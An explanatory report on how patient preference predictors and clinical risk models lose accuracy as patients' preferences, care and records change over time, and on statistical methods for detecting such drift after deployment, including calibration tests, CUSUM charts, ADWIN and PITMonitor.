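A PPP also depends on old statements, but they come from the people who answered its survey. If a hospital in 2026 uses a model based on a 2016 survey, an output of "70% likely to refuse" means that about 70% of similar people refused in 2016. The figure may be wrong for today's patients if the treatment has become safer or public attitudes have changed since then.

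Survey averages may nevertheless stay accurate for longer than one person's record. In the national American surveys described earlier, the share of older people who would accept life-prolonging treatment barely changed over six years, though many individuals reversed their answers.

A patient's age can also mislead the model. If the 80-year-olds in the 2016 survey refused resuscitation more often than the 70-year-olds, the model would predict that a woman becomes more likely to refuse as she gets older. But the two groups also belong to different generations, and the 80-year-olds may have felt the same way at 70. A single survey can't separate the effect of age from that of generation, so the model may predict a change of mind that never happens.

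The preliminary system that Earp and colleagues cited as encouraging used survey data of this kind. In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025) trained three models on data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a European survey of health and ageing. The models were trained to predict whether a person would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. One used demographic data, another information likely to be in a health record, and the third added more detail about the person's own preferences.

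The best accuracy was 70.6%, and all three models did better than the participants' partners. The researchers divided the participants into five groups and predicted each group's answers using models trained on the other four. This tests how well a model predicts the answers of people it was not trained on, but not whether those people would give the same answers six months later.

Ferrario, Göcking and colleagues (2025) report in *Patient preference predictors revisited* that no hospital had adopted a preference predictor in the 18 years since the idea appeared. They blame designers for treating predictors as sophisticated copies of advance directives, which list a few general preferences without covering when and where the decision arises.

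### Digital twins

Earp and colleagues call the P4 a "digital psychological twin". The term comes from engineering, where a digital twin is a computer model that continuously receives data from the physical system it represents. Annoni and colleagues write that a car dashboard that updates from the car's sensors meets this definition, but a static three-dimensional model of the car does not, however precise it is. A language model trained once on a person's writing is closer to the static model, and Annoni and colleagues call it a "frozen snapshot".

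Some medical twins do fit the engineering definition. *ICare-DT* (Li, Qi and colleagues, 2026) presents one for intensive care, trained on 140,473 stays. Every hour it reads new data from 161 channels and updates its forecasts without retraining. Of these channels, 41 are for measurements such as heart rate and 120 are for treatments, and none records what the patient wants. In all 12 comparisons, a forecast that used the latest hours of data was better than the same model's forecast of the same period made six hours into the stay.

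If a hospital showed this twin's forecasts next to Stephan's P4, his heart rate and oxygen levels would update every hour, but the line about amputation would still be based on his old posts. Staff could easily assume that everything on the screen was current.

Annoni and colleagues distinguish three senses in which a language model could be someone's twin. In the weakest sense, its answers resemble the person's. In a stronger sense, it also has access to what the person knew and remembered, and behaves consistently in every part of life. In the strongest sense, it also has similar conscious experiences. They argue that current systems fail to meet even the weakest standard, and cite an experiment in which experts could reliably tell the philosopher Daniel Dennett's answers from those of a model fine-tuned on his writings. Earp and colleagues cite the same experiment as a success, describing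 the model's answers as convincingly similar to Dennett's. On either reading, resemblance is a poor test of a P4, because a model could write exactly like Stephan and still be wrong about what treatment he would want for his foot.

A snapshot is still appropriate if the P4 is meant to capture what a patient valued when last autonomous. A twin updated hour by hour would by now be modelling Stephan's confusion. The problem with his P4 is that its snapshot was taken years too early.

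### What a delay costs

A simple formula gives a sense of how much accuracy a model loses as its data get older. Take a yes-or-no preference. Let a be the probability that the model is right about what the patient wanted when someone recorded the data, and let S be persistence, the probability that the patient's preference today is the same as it was then. The model is right today if it was right then and the preference is the same, or if it was wrong then and the preference has since switched to match its answer. If the model's errors are unrelated to patients' changes of mind, its accuracy today is

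aS + (1 − a)(1 − S).

Persistence depends on how often people switch. Suppose that each patient has the same probability p of switching in any month, in either direction. A patient holds the original preference next month if she holds it now and doesn't switch, or if she has left it and switches back. So if Sₙ is persistence after n months,

Sₙ₊₁ = Sₙ(1 − p) + (1 − Sₙ)p.

Starting from S₀ = 1, this gives

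Sₙ = (1 + (1 − 2p)ⁿ) / 2.

Suppose a is 0.706, the best result from Starke and colleagues, and p is 0.19, the share of the American cancer patients described earlier who gave a different answer after a month. Persistence is then 81% after one month and 62% after three. The model's accuracy falls from about 71% to 63% after one month and 55% after three, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

At this rate, even if staff had written down exactly what the patient wanted, their note would be right only 69% of the time after two months. The Swiss model was right slightly more often about answers from its own survey.

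These figures combine a Swiss survey about resuscitation with a study of dying Americans who chose between longer life and pain relief, so they are not an estimate for any real group of patients. They also count every changed answer as a real change of preference, which overstates the decay. The share who really switched in that month could be about 2% or about 12%, depending on how many answers were mistaken (see the section on noise). The table shows the model's accuracy at each rate, starting from 70.6%.

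| Patients who really switch each month | After 1 month | After 3 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 70% | 68% | 63% |
| 12% | 66% | 59% | 51% |
| 19% | 63% | 55% | 50% |

At the lowest rate, the model would still perform nearly as well after three months as it did when new, but after a year it would lose more than a third of its advantage over a coin toss. At the highest rate, it would lose about three-quarters of that advantage in the first three months. Nobody can say which row is closest for seriously ill patients without first measuring the noise.

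Assuming that errors and changes are unrelated probably also makes the decay look faster than it is, because undecided patients are likely to be both harder to predict and quicker to switch. Suppose that half the patients never switch and the model is right about 81% of them, while the other half switch 38% of the time each month and the model starts out right about only 60%. The overall switching rate is still 19% and the starting accuracy is still about 71%, but accuracy after three months is 66% instead of 55%, because the model remains as accurate as before for the patients who never switch, even though it is now little better than chance for the undecided half.

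### Testing a prediction months later

No published study appears to have compared a model's predictions of treatment preferences with what the same patients said they wanted months later. Several have tested models on answers the researchers held back from the same questionnaire. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, GPT-4 received 28 choices made by each of 50 synthetic cancer patients and predicted 20 more. In *CAN AI LEARN PATIENT PREFERENCES?*, GPT-4 predicted one of the six choices that each of 605 synthetic patients made between donor kidneys. Researchers generated the patients in both studies from real survey responses, and neither study allowed time for the patients' health to decline or their preferences to change.

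Other researchers compare a digital twin's accuracy with people's own consistency when they answer the same questions twice. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) describes twins built from more than 500 answers per person that predicted 71.7% of further answers correctly, or 87.7% of the accuracy reached by predicting people's answers from their own earlier ones. This comparison allows for noise in people's answers, but few people's values will have had time to really change if the second round comes only two weeks after the first, as it did for the interview-based agents Earp and colleagues cite.

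Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) came closest to a test over time in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, which used a Dutch household panel that questions the same people year after year. They gave language models each person's background and answers from before 2023, then had the models predict that person's answers from 2023 onwards. On the panel's regular questions, on topics such as health, religion and politics, the best versions matched 53% to 54% of answers exactly. A model given only the questions matched 48%.

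The personal history therefore added only about six percentage points. Jia and colleagues advise the most caution when predicting individuals, and found that the models did worst for people with unusual patterns of answers. But we can't tell from the study how much accuracy the models lost because their data was old. The later questions came from different questionnaires than the earlier answers, so a model could fail because the person had changed or because it had never seen a similar question. Separating these two causes would require running the same test on answers given before 2023.

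*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) used 16 rounds of an American survey from April 2020 to January 2021. The survey could have revealed the effects of ageing data, but the researchers gave each twin the person's answers from the same round it had to predict. They were testing whether telling the model the date and recent events improved its predictions.

Studies of surrogates have the same gap. The ideal test would compare a surrogate's decision with what the patient wants while incapacitated. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* explains that nobody can find this out, so most researchers ask competent patients about hypothetical scenarios and ask surrogates to guess their answers. One review covered 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates.

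Earp and colleagues propose to start the same way with the P4, by comparing its predictions and those of surrogates with competent people's answers to detailed scenarios. They would then study people close to losing capacity, including some identified only after they had lost it. The P4 would use only data from before the loss, and researchers would compare its predictions with what the patients said shortly before losing capacity and with what those who recovered said later.

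This is a much better test of the frozen-self problem, because the last answer before incapacity is close to what the P4 is meant to predict, but it is hard to carry out. Stephan's infection came without warning, so researchers would have to question many people like him regularly and wait for some to fall ill. Answers after recovery come only from survivors, and Earp and colleagues acknowledge that the illness may have changed what those people want.

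A simpler study could measure the ageing directly. Researchers would stop adding data to the model on a fixed date and ask patients the same questions that day, a few days later to measure the noise, and again after three and six months. Etkind and colleagues' study had much of this design, but it had no short retest, and only 64 of the 82 participants remained by the second round. The scenarios would have to stay the same throughout, since changing them might also change the answers. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), a small study of an AI agent for advance care planning, 9 of 15 participants revised at least one preference over five rounds of different scenarios.

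The researchers would also need to score predictions separately for patients whose answers changed and those whose answers didn't. Among the cancer patients, a program that repeated each person's first answer would have been right 81% of the time a month later. That is a higher score than any of the Swiss models achieved, even though the program would have been wrong about every patient whose answer had changed.

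## How clinical risk models lose accuracy as care and records change

Even if Marta found out exactly what Stephan values today, the decision would also depend on his chances of survival with and without an amputation. If those estimates come from an outdated model, the decision can still go wrong.

Surgeons already use risk models to help patients decide whether to have an operation. EuroSCORE II predicts the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. *Dynamics in cardiac surgery* (van Dijk, Leeuwenberg and colleagues, 2023) describes the model's purpose as helping clinicians and patients judge whether the benefits of surgery outweigh that risk. The American College of Surgeons has offered a calculator covering many kinds of operation for over ten years, and *Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) lists informed consent among the calculator's uses.

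### An operation refused on the wrong odds

Suppose a woman with a failing heart valve is deciding whether to have surgery. Let 1 be the value she puts on life after a successful operation, 0 the value of dying in hospital, and u the value of carrying on without surgery. If the risk of dying is p, the operation is worth (1 − p) × 1 + p × 0 to her, so she should accept it when

p < 1 − u.

She is breathless but still sees her friends, and she puts u at 0.95. She would therefore accept any risk below 5%.

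A patient refuses an operation because her surgeon's model puts her risk of death at 7.6%. The model is old, though, and only 2.8% of patients like her now die, a risk she would have accepted. Her surgeon asks what she wants and respects her answer, but the outdated estimate still leaves her with the option she likes less.

The error changes the decision only for patients whose highest acceptable risk lies between the two figures. Patients who would accept a 10% risk would have the operation either way, and those who would accept at most 1% would still refuse it.

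Her refusal also goes into her records. A P4 trained on them could learn that she avoids surgery, when she was only avoiding a 7.6% risk of death. If another surgeon quotes a 2.8% risk next year and she agrees, a study of preferences would record a change in her preferences, although u is still 0.95.

Models can also understate risk. *External validation of EuroSCORE II, additive EuroSCORE, and the STS predicted risk* found that at a Latin American heart centre 2,600 metres above sea level, 3.1% of the patients EuroSCORE II rated as lowest-risk died, compared with an average prediction of 1.3%. A patient there who would accept at most a 2% risk of death might have agreed to an operation she would otherwise have refused. The study tested the model in a new setting, not a later year, but a model that understated risk because it was out of date would mislead patients in the same way.

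### Kidney injury and heart surgery

Two sets of findings showed that models go out of date while still ranking patients well. *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (2017) examined seven models that predict which patients will develop kidney injury in hospital. The researchers built all seven from 2003 admissions to US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) hospitals, then tested them on the next nine years of admissions.

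All seven models maintained their discrimination but overestimated the risk. This error grew over time for the regression models but stayed small and steady for the neural network and the random forest, a method that combines many decision trees.

*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) reports that the share of patients who developed kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2% over the period. A model that kept predicting an average risk of 7.7% would have overstated the risk by about a quarter by the end, even if it ranked every patient correctly. In a thesis on the same VA hospitals, *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, Davis (2017) found a similar pattern in models of death within 30 days of admission.

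Van Calster and colleagues describe a study of the original EuroSCORE, a model published in 1999, that covered 317,292 heart operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, the model predicted that 5.6% of patients would die in hospital, and 4.1% did. By the end, it predicted 7.6%, and 2.8% did, which are the figures used in the valve example. The area under the curve, the usual measure of discrimination, stayed between 0.79 and 0.85.

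Predicted death rates rose because patients were getting older and more of them had recently had a heart attack. Deaths still fell, because care was improving faster than patients were getting sicker. *Cardiac surgery in older patients* reports that the death rate among patients in their eighties halved over 15 years, to 4.4%, while their average EuroSCORE stayed high. Better anaesthesia and care around the operation probably contributed.

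EuroSCORE II replaced the original in 2012. Van Dijk and colleagues tested it on 103,404 Dutch operations from 2013 to 2019 and found that it, too, overestimated deaths. For aortic valve surgery, it predicted yearly death rates of 4.6% to 5.1%, while the actual rates were 2.9% to 3.5%. This is a weaker example of drift, because the error was present from the start and did not grow substantially. A model can already be out of date, or wrong for a country, when a hospital adopts it. According to EuroSCORE's own history, work on a third version has begun in case the second becomes outdated.

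### Why calibration usually fails first

Many risk models have the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

where the x's are facts about the patient, the b's are their weights, and a sets the general level of risk. If care improves equally for everyone, the correct value of a falls and the weights stay the same. As in the earlier example of a drug that halves everyone's risk, every prediction is now too high but the patients are still in the right order.

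By 2011, the average EuroSCORE prediction implied odds of death nearly three times the actual odds. If the model overstated every patient's odds by the same factor, patients with predicted risks of 2%, 8% and 20% had actual risks of about 0.7%, 3% and 8%.

Discrimination falls when something changes the order of patients by risk, such as a new treatment that helps only people with diabetes, or a blood test result that used to arrive before the prediction and now arrives after it. It also falls when patients become more alike, because the model has less to tell them apart by. Even without any of these changes, a general improvement in care is enough to spoil calibration.

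A model can be poorly calibrated even when its average prediction is correct. *Perioperative risk scores* describes the calibration slope, which is 1 when predictions are spread out by the right amount and below 1 when they are too extreme. For example, a model might predict a risk close to 100% for a group in which 75% of patients have the outcome, and a risk close to zero for a group in which 25% do. A hospital that checked only the average prediction could miss this problem.

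### Changes in patients and records

If a model's estimates are right for every kind of patient, they stay right when the mix of patients changes, which is called covariate shift. Few models are that good, and one built mainly on routine bypass operations may poorly predict the results of complex ones. Van Calster and colleagues also list patients' preferences among the things that change over time. Those preferences affect who has surgery, just as they affect who receives resuscitation.

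The mix of patients can also change suddenly. Davis and colleagues report that alerts from one sepsis model rose by 43% early in the coronavirus pandemic, and that the model was temporarily switched off.

Records can change while patients stay the same. Van Calster and colleagues describe a study of women with ovarian tumours in which the recorded use of hormonal therapy ranged from about 0% to 20% depending on the clinician. Clinicians differed in how thoroughly they asked about it and in what they counted as hormonal therapy. If more thorough clinicians took over at a hospital, recorded use would suddenly rise.

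The outcome a model predicts is also something that staff record. In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024), Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues studied models for delirium, sepsis and kidney injury at two German hospitals. At one, recorded delirium became more common as staff made extensive efforts to recognise it. The researchers left out the earlier years because so many cases seemed to be mislabelled, which also removed some of the drift they might have found.

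The researchers found calibration shifts for delirium and sepsis but none for kidney injury. They suspect the labels explain the difference, because the hospitals identified delirium and sepsis from billing-style diagnosis codes and kidney injury by fixed clinical criteria. They did not test this, but they ruled out the smaller number of delirium and sepsis cases as the cause.

Sometimes the outcome a model predicts depends on what people choose to do. The VA scores more than five million veterans a year for their chance of being admitted to hospital or dying within 90 days. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, recalculated the scores for 2016 to 2020. Among the 10% of veterans with the highest scores, the share who were then admitted or died fell from 18.3% to 14.3%. This share did not fall significantly before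 the pandemic.

The model's ranking had barely deteriorated. The top tenth contained about 48% of all the veterans who were admitted or died, both at the start and at the end. But the share of all veterans who were admitted or died fell from 3.8% to 3.0%. That decline alone would have lowered the rate in the top tenth from 18.3% to about 14.4%.

Veterans may have needed hospital care less often, or they may have stayed away for fear of infection. Admissions would also fall if more people came to prefer treatment at home, and the model would then overstate the risk because preferences had changed. This matters for seriously ill veterans because several VA offices use the scores to track how many high-risk patients receive palliative care. By the last year, the group they tracked included more people who were not about to be admitted or die.

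### When the prediction changes the outcome

A model can also lose accuracy because doctors act on it. Suppose it estimates a 40% risk of death for each of 100 patients, their doctors watch them more closely, and 25 die instead of 40. The model now seems to overestimate the risk, although it was right about what would have happened without the extra care. Van Calster and colleagues call this a particularly difficult problem, because nobody can observe that outcome. *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department* predicts that T-MACS, an algorithm that helps emergency doctors diagnose heart problems, will lose accuracy in the same way.

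A prediction can also cause the outcome it predicts. If a family chooses comfort care because they hear that a man has a 90% chance of dying, he will probably die, and the model will look accurate even if intensive treatment would have saved him. The woman who refused valve surgery would probably have survived it, but nobody learns this because she never appears in the surgical results. The error should still be visible among patients who had the surgery.

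### Missing and late data

In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four AI systems in use at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months each, during which nobody changed the models or their alert thresholds. Kopanitsa found that calibration worsened most when inputs were missing or arrived late. Changes in patients' demographics had only a weak and inconsistent link with worsening calibration.

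Two of the systems lost accuracy in quite different ways over time. System A predicts which inpatients will need intensive care within 24 hours, and System D uses scans to predict bad outcomes within 30 days.

| | Before use | First 6 months | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A, area under the curve | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| System A, calibration slope | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| System D, area under the curve | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
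| System D, calibration slope | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

System A fits the usual pattern. Its calibration had clearly worsened within six months, when its discrimination had hardly changed. System D fits less well, because its discrimination fell about as early as its calibration and eventually fell further than in any other system. So a hospital that checks only calibration could also miss a loss of accuracy.

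The evidence on causes is weaker than the evidence that performance declined. Each system contributed only about two dozen monthly data points. Missing data and miscalibration both increased over those months, but they may not be connected. Kopanitsa reports that the data problems came first, but this doesn't rule out a common cause, such as a busier hospital.

Staff responses to System A's predictions may also explain its early decline. Ward staff reviewed a list of the patients it flagged, and if they prevented some transfers to intensive care, the predictions would have started to look too high as soon as the system went live. Kopanitsa acknowledges this kind of feedback but does not measure it. The systems are anonymous and the data are restricted, so other researchers can't easily check the results, and results from four systems in one organisation are weak evidence of how quickly models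 decline elsewhere.

### Drift that differs between groups

A model can also go out of date faster for some patients than for others, which Davis and colleagues call fairness drift. They used the inputs of the American College of Surgeons' calculator to build three models from VA operations in 2013, predicting death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days. They then tracked the models, with and without updates, through nearly 1.6 million operations from 2014 to 2023. All three lost calibration and accuracy, even though they were random forests, the type that had held up well in the kidney study.

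Accuracy here means the share of patients the model put on the correct side of a fixed cut-off, such as a 3.7% risk of pneumonia. Few patients had any of these complications, so most errors were false alarms.

The pneumonia model lost accuracy for both Black and White patients, but more for Black patients. Updating the model improved accuracy for both groups but did not close the gap. The other two models showed no such drift by race.

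The accuracy gap between women and men widened in all three models. Predictions were more accurate for women from the start, probably in part because fewer women had complications. Updating the models returned the gap to about its original size for readmission and reduced its growth for death, but made no clear difference for pneumonia.

The pneumonia model's calibration stayed about the same for women but worsened for men, so the gap between them shrank. By that measure the model became fairer, though its estimates for women had not improved. Updating the model then helped men more than women, which widened the gap again. Men had about ten times as many operations as women, so an update fitted to the whole population will mostly fit men.

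A patient deciding whether to have surgery is told her risk as a percentage, so calibration matters more to her than accuracy at a cut-off. The differences in calibration between Black and White patients were mostly stable over the ten years, so the racial gap in the pneumonia model is more worrying for automatic alerts than for consent. Davis and colleagues describe the study as exploratory. They did not correct for multiple testing, and they had too few patients of other races to include them in the comparison.

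### Drift without a measurable loss

Miscalibration does not always lead to worse decisions. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues found no significant change over the years in their models' net benefit, which counts correct alerts and subtracts a penalty for false ones:

net benefit = (true positives / N) − (false positives / N) × t / (1 − t)

N is the number of patients and t is the predicted risk at which the model raises an alert. A low t means the hospital would accept many false alarms to catch one real case.

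At one hospital, the sepsis model raised an alert at a risk of 2.67%. At that threshold, about 36 false alarms cancel out one correct alert. Between 2018 and 2021, the share of patients who triggered an alert rose from 11.9% to 17.2%, although sepsis did not become more common. That is about five extra false alarms per 100 patients, but in the formula they carry only as much weight as one missed case of sepsis per 700 patients.

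So the finding depends on false alarms doing little harm. That assumption may be reasonable if a nurse only has to take another look at the patient, but less so if staff tire of alerts and start to ignore them. The study also replayed old records instead of observing the models in use, and many of the researchers work for Dedalus, a healthcare software company.

The result is harder to apply to decisions about surgery. A hospital can choose one threshold for a sepsis alert and check that the model still works at that threshold. Patients considering an operation differ in how much risk they will accept, perhaps 2%, 5% or 20%, so an error anywhere in that range could lead some of them to a choice they would not have made with the right figure.

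## Detecting drift after a model is in use

A surgeon who quotes a 7.6% risk of death when the true figure is 2.8% won't learn of the error from any one patient, because most patients survive either way. To find it, someone has to compare many predictions with what happened to the patients. Few makers of AI tools seem to plan for this. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review that found 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration included a plan for monitoring after release.

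### Comparing inputs

The quickest monitors use only the model's inputs. A hospital keeps a reference sample, such as last year's patients, and compares it with recent ones. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, give an alarm rule of the form

distance(P_ref, P_cur) > ε

where P_ref and P_cur are the reference and current distributions of inputs, and ε is a threshold that the hospital chooses. For a single input such as age, a common measure of distance is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. If 40% of last year's patients were under 70 and only 25% of this month's are, the gap at that age is 15 percentage points. With 500 patients in each sample, chance alone would produce a gap of more than about 9 points only 5% of the time.

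These checks can raise an alarm within days because they don't require outcome data. In the four systems that Kopanitsa followed, slow documentation delayed the checks against outcomes.

An input monitor can't detect concept drift, and it can mislead staff about what has changed. As the original EuroSCORE went out of date, patients were getting sicker while deaths fell. An input monitor would probably have raised an alarm, and staff might have concluded that surgery was becoming more dangerous. Many alarms also turn out not to matter. A hospital that tests 100 inputs separately at the 5% level should expect about five false alarms in each round of testing. Tests that combine all the inputs avoid this but need larger samples, as Dolin and colleagues point out.

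A hospital can monitor a model's outputs in the same way, which is useful when an outside company supplies the model and may alter it. Guan and colleagues describe a study in which GPT-4 changed 25.5% of its answers to radiology exam questions when researchers repeated them several months later. A hospital running a P4 on a company's language model could ask it the same questions about the same patient every month. If the answers change while the patient's documents stay the same, the cause is the model. Some changes will be random, so staff should also ask twice on the same day to measure this variation.

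### Rolling intercept and slope

To detect a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes, a hospital generally needs the outcomes. Each month, staff can take the most recent patients whose outcomes they know and fit

log(q / (1 − q)) = a + b log(p / (1 − p))

where p is the model's prediction and q is the actual probability of death. In a well-calibrated model, the intercept a is 0 and b, the calibration slope described earlier, is 1. If better care has halved everyone's odds of death, a is log(0.5), or about −0.69, and b is still 1. The hospital raises an alarm when the confidence interval for either number excludes its target.

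A model's calibration intercept can drift while its calibration slope barely changes. *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* reports simulations in which events became steadily rarer or more common. The intercept of a model that nobody updated moved further from 0 at each check, while its slope stayed within 0.02 of 1.

The delay depends on the length of the window. Suppose the odds of death halve on 1 July and the hospital uses a six-month window. At the end of September, half the patients in the window will have had their operations before the change, so the intercept will have moved only about halfway. If the outcome is death within 30 days, the hospital must wait another month for complete outcomes from the September patients.

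A shorter window shows a change sooner but contains more noise. A hospital that performs 200 operations a month at a 5% risk of death expects 10 deaths. If the risk halved, it would expect five, but about one month in sixteen would have five or fewer deaths even if the risk had not changed. Full calibration curves, which show the error at every level of risk, need still more patients, as *Calibration* (2019) notes.

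A hospital that wants a simpler check can divide observed deaths by expected deaths. Like any check of averages, this ratio can hide errors that cancel out, and it can be hard to interpret. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, tracked a readmission model at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. The ratio of observed to expected readmissions varied without a clear trend for two and a half years, then may have begun to fall. If the hospital uses the model to judge its own care, a falling ratio is good news because fewer patients are coming back than expected, but for a patient who wants to know her own risk, it means the model is overestimating that risk.

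They also tracked a model that predicts suicidal thoughts and suicide attempts. During its first year in use, staff would typically have had to screen 19 flagged patients to find one who had either within 30 days. In February 2021 that number jumped to 136. The hospital had started applying the model to a much broader group of patients, and in the original group the number was only 22.

Data-entry errors can also trigger false alarms. Ebrahim (2026), in *A grouped calibration test for logistic regression*, simulated a correct model and corrupted one record in a thousand, as if someone had misplaced a decimal point. The false-alarm rate of one standard calibration test rose from 5% to 12%, and with ten corrupted records it reached 63%. Ebrahim's own test groups patients by predicted risk and compares observed and expected events in each group, which limits the influence of any one record.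 With ten groups, its false-alarm rate stayed below 10% when up to about ten records had exaggerated values.

### Calibration curves that update themselves

Davis's *Stabilizing Calibration of Clinical Prediction Models in Non-Stationary Environments* presents a monitor that doesn't require anyone to choose a window. It keeps a running calibration curve, which translates each predicted risk into the risk that recent patients faced. For example, the curve might show that 12% of recent patients with a predicted 20% risk of death died. After each new outcome, the program adjusts the curve slightly towards it, so recent patients count for more than earlier ones.

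For each patient, the program then records the gap between the model's prediction and the curve. A second procedure, adaptive windowing (ADWIN), keeps a list of these gaps, called a window, and tries splitting it into older and newer parts at different points. If the average gap is larger in the newer part by more than chance would explain, ADWIN raises an alarm and drops the older part. The window therefore grows while the model is stable and shrinks after a change. In simulations, the gaps left after an alarm came mostly from patients seen after the change, so those patients' data could also be used to update the model.

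The delay depends partly on how far each outcome moves the curve. Smaller adjustments make the curve less likely to follow noise but slower to follow a real change. ADWIN compares averages, so it can also miss a change that makes predictions worse for some patients and better for others.

### Cumulative-sum charts

A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart adds up evidence of a particular change, one patient at a time. Factories have long used such charts for quality control, and Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift*, designed one for calibration. The user first chooses a change worth detecting. If that change had happened, a patient with a predicted risk of p would really have a risk of

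g = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ).

Here δ raises or lowers the odds for everyone, and γ makes the predictions more or less extreme. To detect a halving of the odds of death, the user sets δ to 0.5 and γ to 1. Each patient then gets a score W, which is log(g / p) if the patient died and log((1 − g) / (1 − p)) if the patient survived. The score is positive when halved odds explain the outcome better than the model's own prediction does. The running total is

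Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + Wₜ)

and the chart raises an alarm when S passes a limit. Here is how it would run for six patients.

| Patient | Predicted risk | Outcome | W | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | Survived | +0.11 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 40% | Survived | +0.22 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 10% | Died | −0.64 | 0 |
| 4 | 30% | Survived | +0.16 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 5% | Survived | +0.03 | 0.19 |
| 6 | 40% | Survived | +0.22 | 0.41 |

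The second patient's survival adds more to the total than the fifth's because the second patient had a higher predicted risk, 40%, so survival is stronger evidence that the model overestimates risk. The third patient's death brings the total back to zero. The total can't fall below zero, so a long period of accurate predictions can't delay a later alarm.

Suppose every patient has a predicted risk of 7.6%, the true risk has fallen to 2.8%, and the limit is 3. Each survivor adds 0.039 and each death subtracts 0.654. The chart would then raise an alarm after about 140 patients, on average. If the predictions were still right, it would give a false alarm roughly once every 1,500 patients. A lower limit would make both true and false alarms come sooner.

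Franck and colleagues use a chart limit that changes as patients arrive. At each step, they simulate 5,000 possible outcomes, assuming the predictions are right, and set the limit so that only 0.5% of the simulated totals exceed it. When patients were added one at a time, their chart for detecting a doubling of the odds gave a false alarm about once every 234 patients. When the odds had doubled, the chart took 37 patients on average to detect it, though one run in ten took more than 76.

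That is much sooner than after 140 patients, partly because their limit allows more false alarms and their simulated risks were spread evenly from 0% to 100%. In low-risk surgery, each outcome carries less information because nearly everyone survives whether the risk is 3% or 8%.

The main weakness of a CUSUM chart is that the user has to decide in advance what kind of change to look for. A chart set up to detect a fall in the odds won't signal a rise. A hospital can run a second chart for rises, and others for predictions that have become too extreme or not extreme enough, but each extra chart adds false alarms.

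### Tests that allow constant checking

A hospital that runs an ordinary test once, at the 5% level, has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If it repeats the test every month on new patients, its chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. With weekly tests, it is 93%. An anytime-valid test keeps the total chance of a false alarm below a fixed level, no matter how often or how long staff check.

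*When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, March 2026) introduced PITMonitor, a method for detecting drift. Suppose a model predicts how long each patient will stay in hospital. PITMonitor first records where the actual stay falls in the model's predicted distribution. A patient who stays exactly the predicted median time scores 0.5, and one who stays longer than the model expected for 95% of similar patients scores 0.95.

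It then ranks each new score among all the earlier ones. As long as the relation between predictions and outcomes is stable, a new score is equally likely to take any rank. If patients start going home sooner than predicted, low ranks become more common.

The program in effect bets on where the next rank will fall, staking more on the ranks that have come up most often. If nothing has changed, these bets are fair and it can't expect to make money. Its winnings after patient t are

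Mₜ = eₜ(Mₜ₋₁ + 1 / (t(t + 1)))

where eₜ is the payout for each unit staked. The small fraction is fresh money for the possibility that a change begins with this patient, and all the fresh money ever added comes to 1. A gambler who brings 1 unit to a fair game has at most a 5% chance of ever holding 20, so PITMonitor raises an alarm when M reaches 20.

Farran tested PITMonitor on 10,000 artificial data streams, each with 2,500 cases before a change and 2,500 after. It detected the change in 96.2% of them and gave a false alarm before the change in the other 3.8%. The average delay was 77 cases for a sudden change, 189 for a gradual one, and 1,919 for a change that began in one part of the data and then spread.

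ADWIN did better on this test. It detected 99.1% of the changes, with average delays of 27, 27 and 115 cases, and gave false alarms in 0.9% of the streams. But ADWIN's false-alarm guarantee applies only to a single window, so the rate might not stay at 0.9% over years of monitoring. Four of the other six methods gave false alarms in about 90% or more of the streams, though Farran ran them at their default settings.

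The long delay in detecting changes that start small matters in medicine because a new treatment may help only one group of patients at first. A hospital that performs 600 heart operations a year would need more than three years to reach 1,919 cases. PITMonitor also detects only changes in calibration, including improvements, so a model that was wrong from its first day, as EuroSCORE II was in the Netherlands, would never set off an alarm. Farran's test used a model that predicts a number, so a hospital would still have to check how well the method works for yes-or-no outcomes such as death.

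### Estimating accuracy without outcomes

Outcomes can take months to arrive, so researchers have tried to estimate a model's current accuracy without them. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes one approach, importance weighting. Suppose a model is right for 90% of patients under 70 and 70% of older patients. In the reference data, 80% of patients were under 70, so the model was right 86% of the time. This month, 40% are under 70. Importance weighting counts each younger patient in the reference data as half a patient and each older one as three, which matches the new mix and gives an estimated accuracy of 78%.

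Other methods estimate accuracy from the model's own confidence. *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift* (2023) describes one that treats a fall in average confidence as an equal fall in accuracy, and another that counts every prediction below a certain confidence as wrong.

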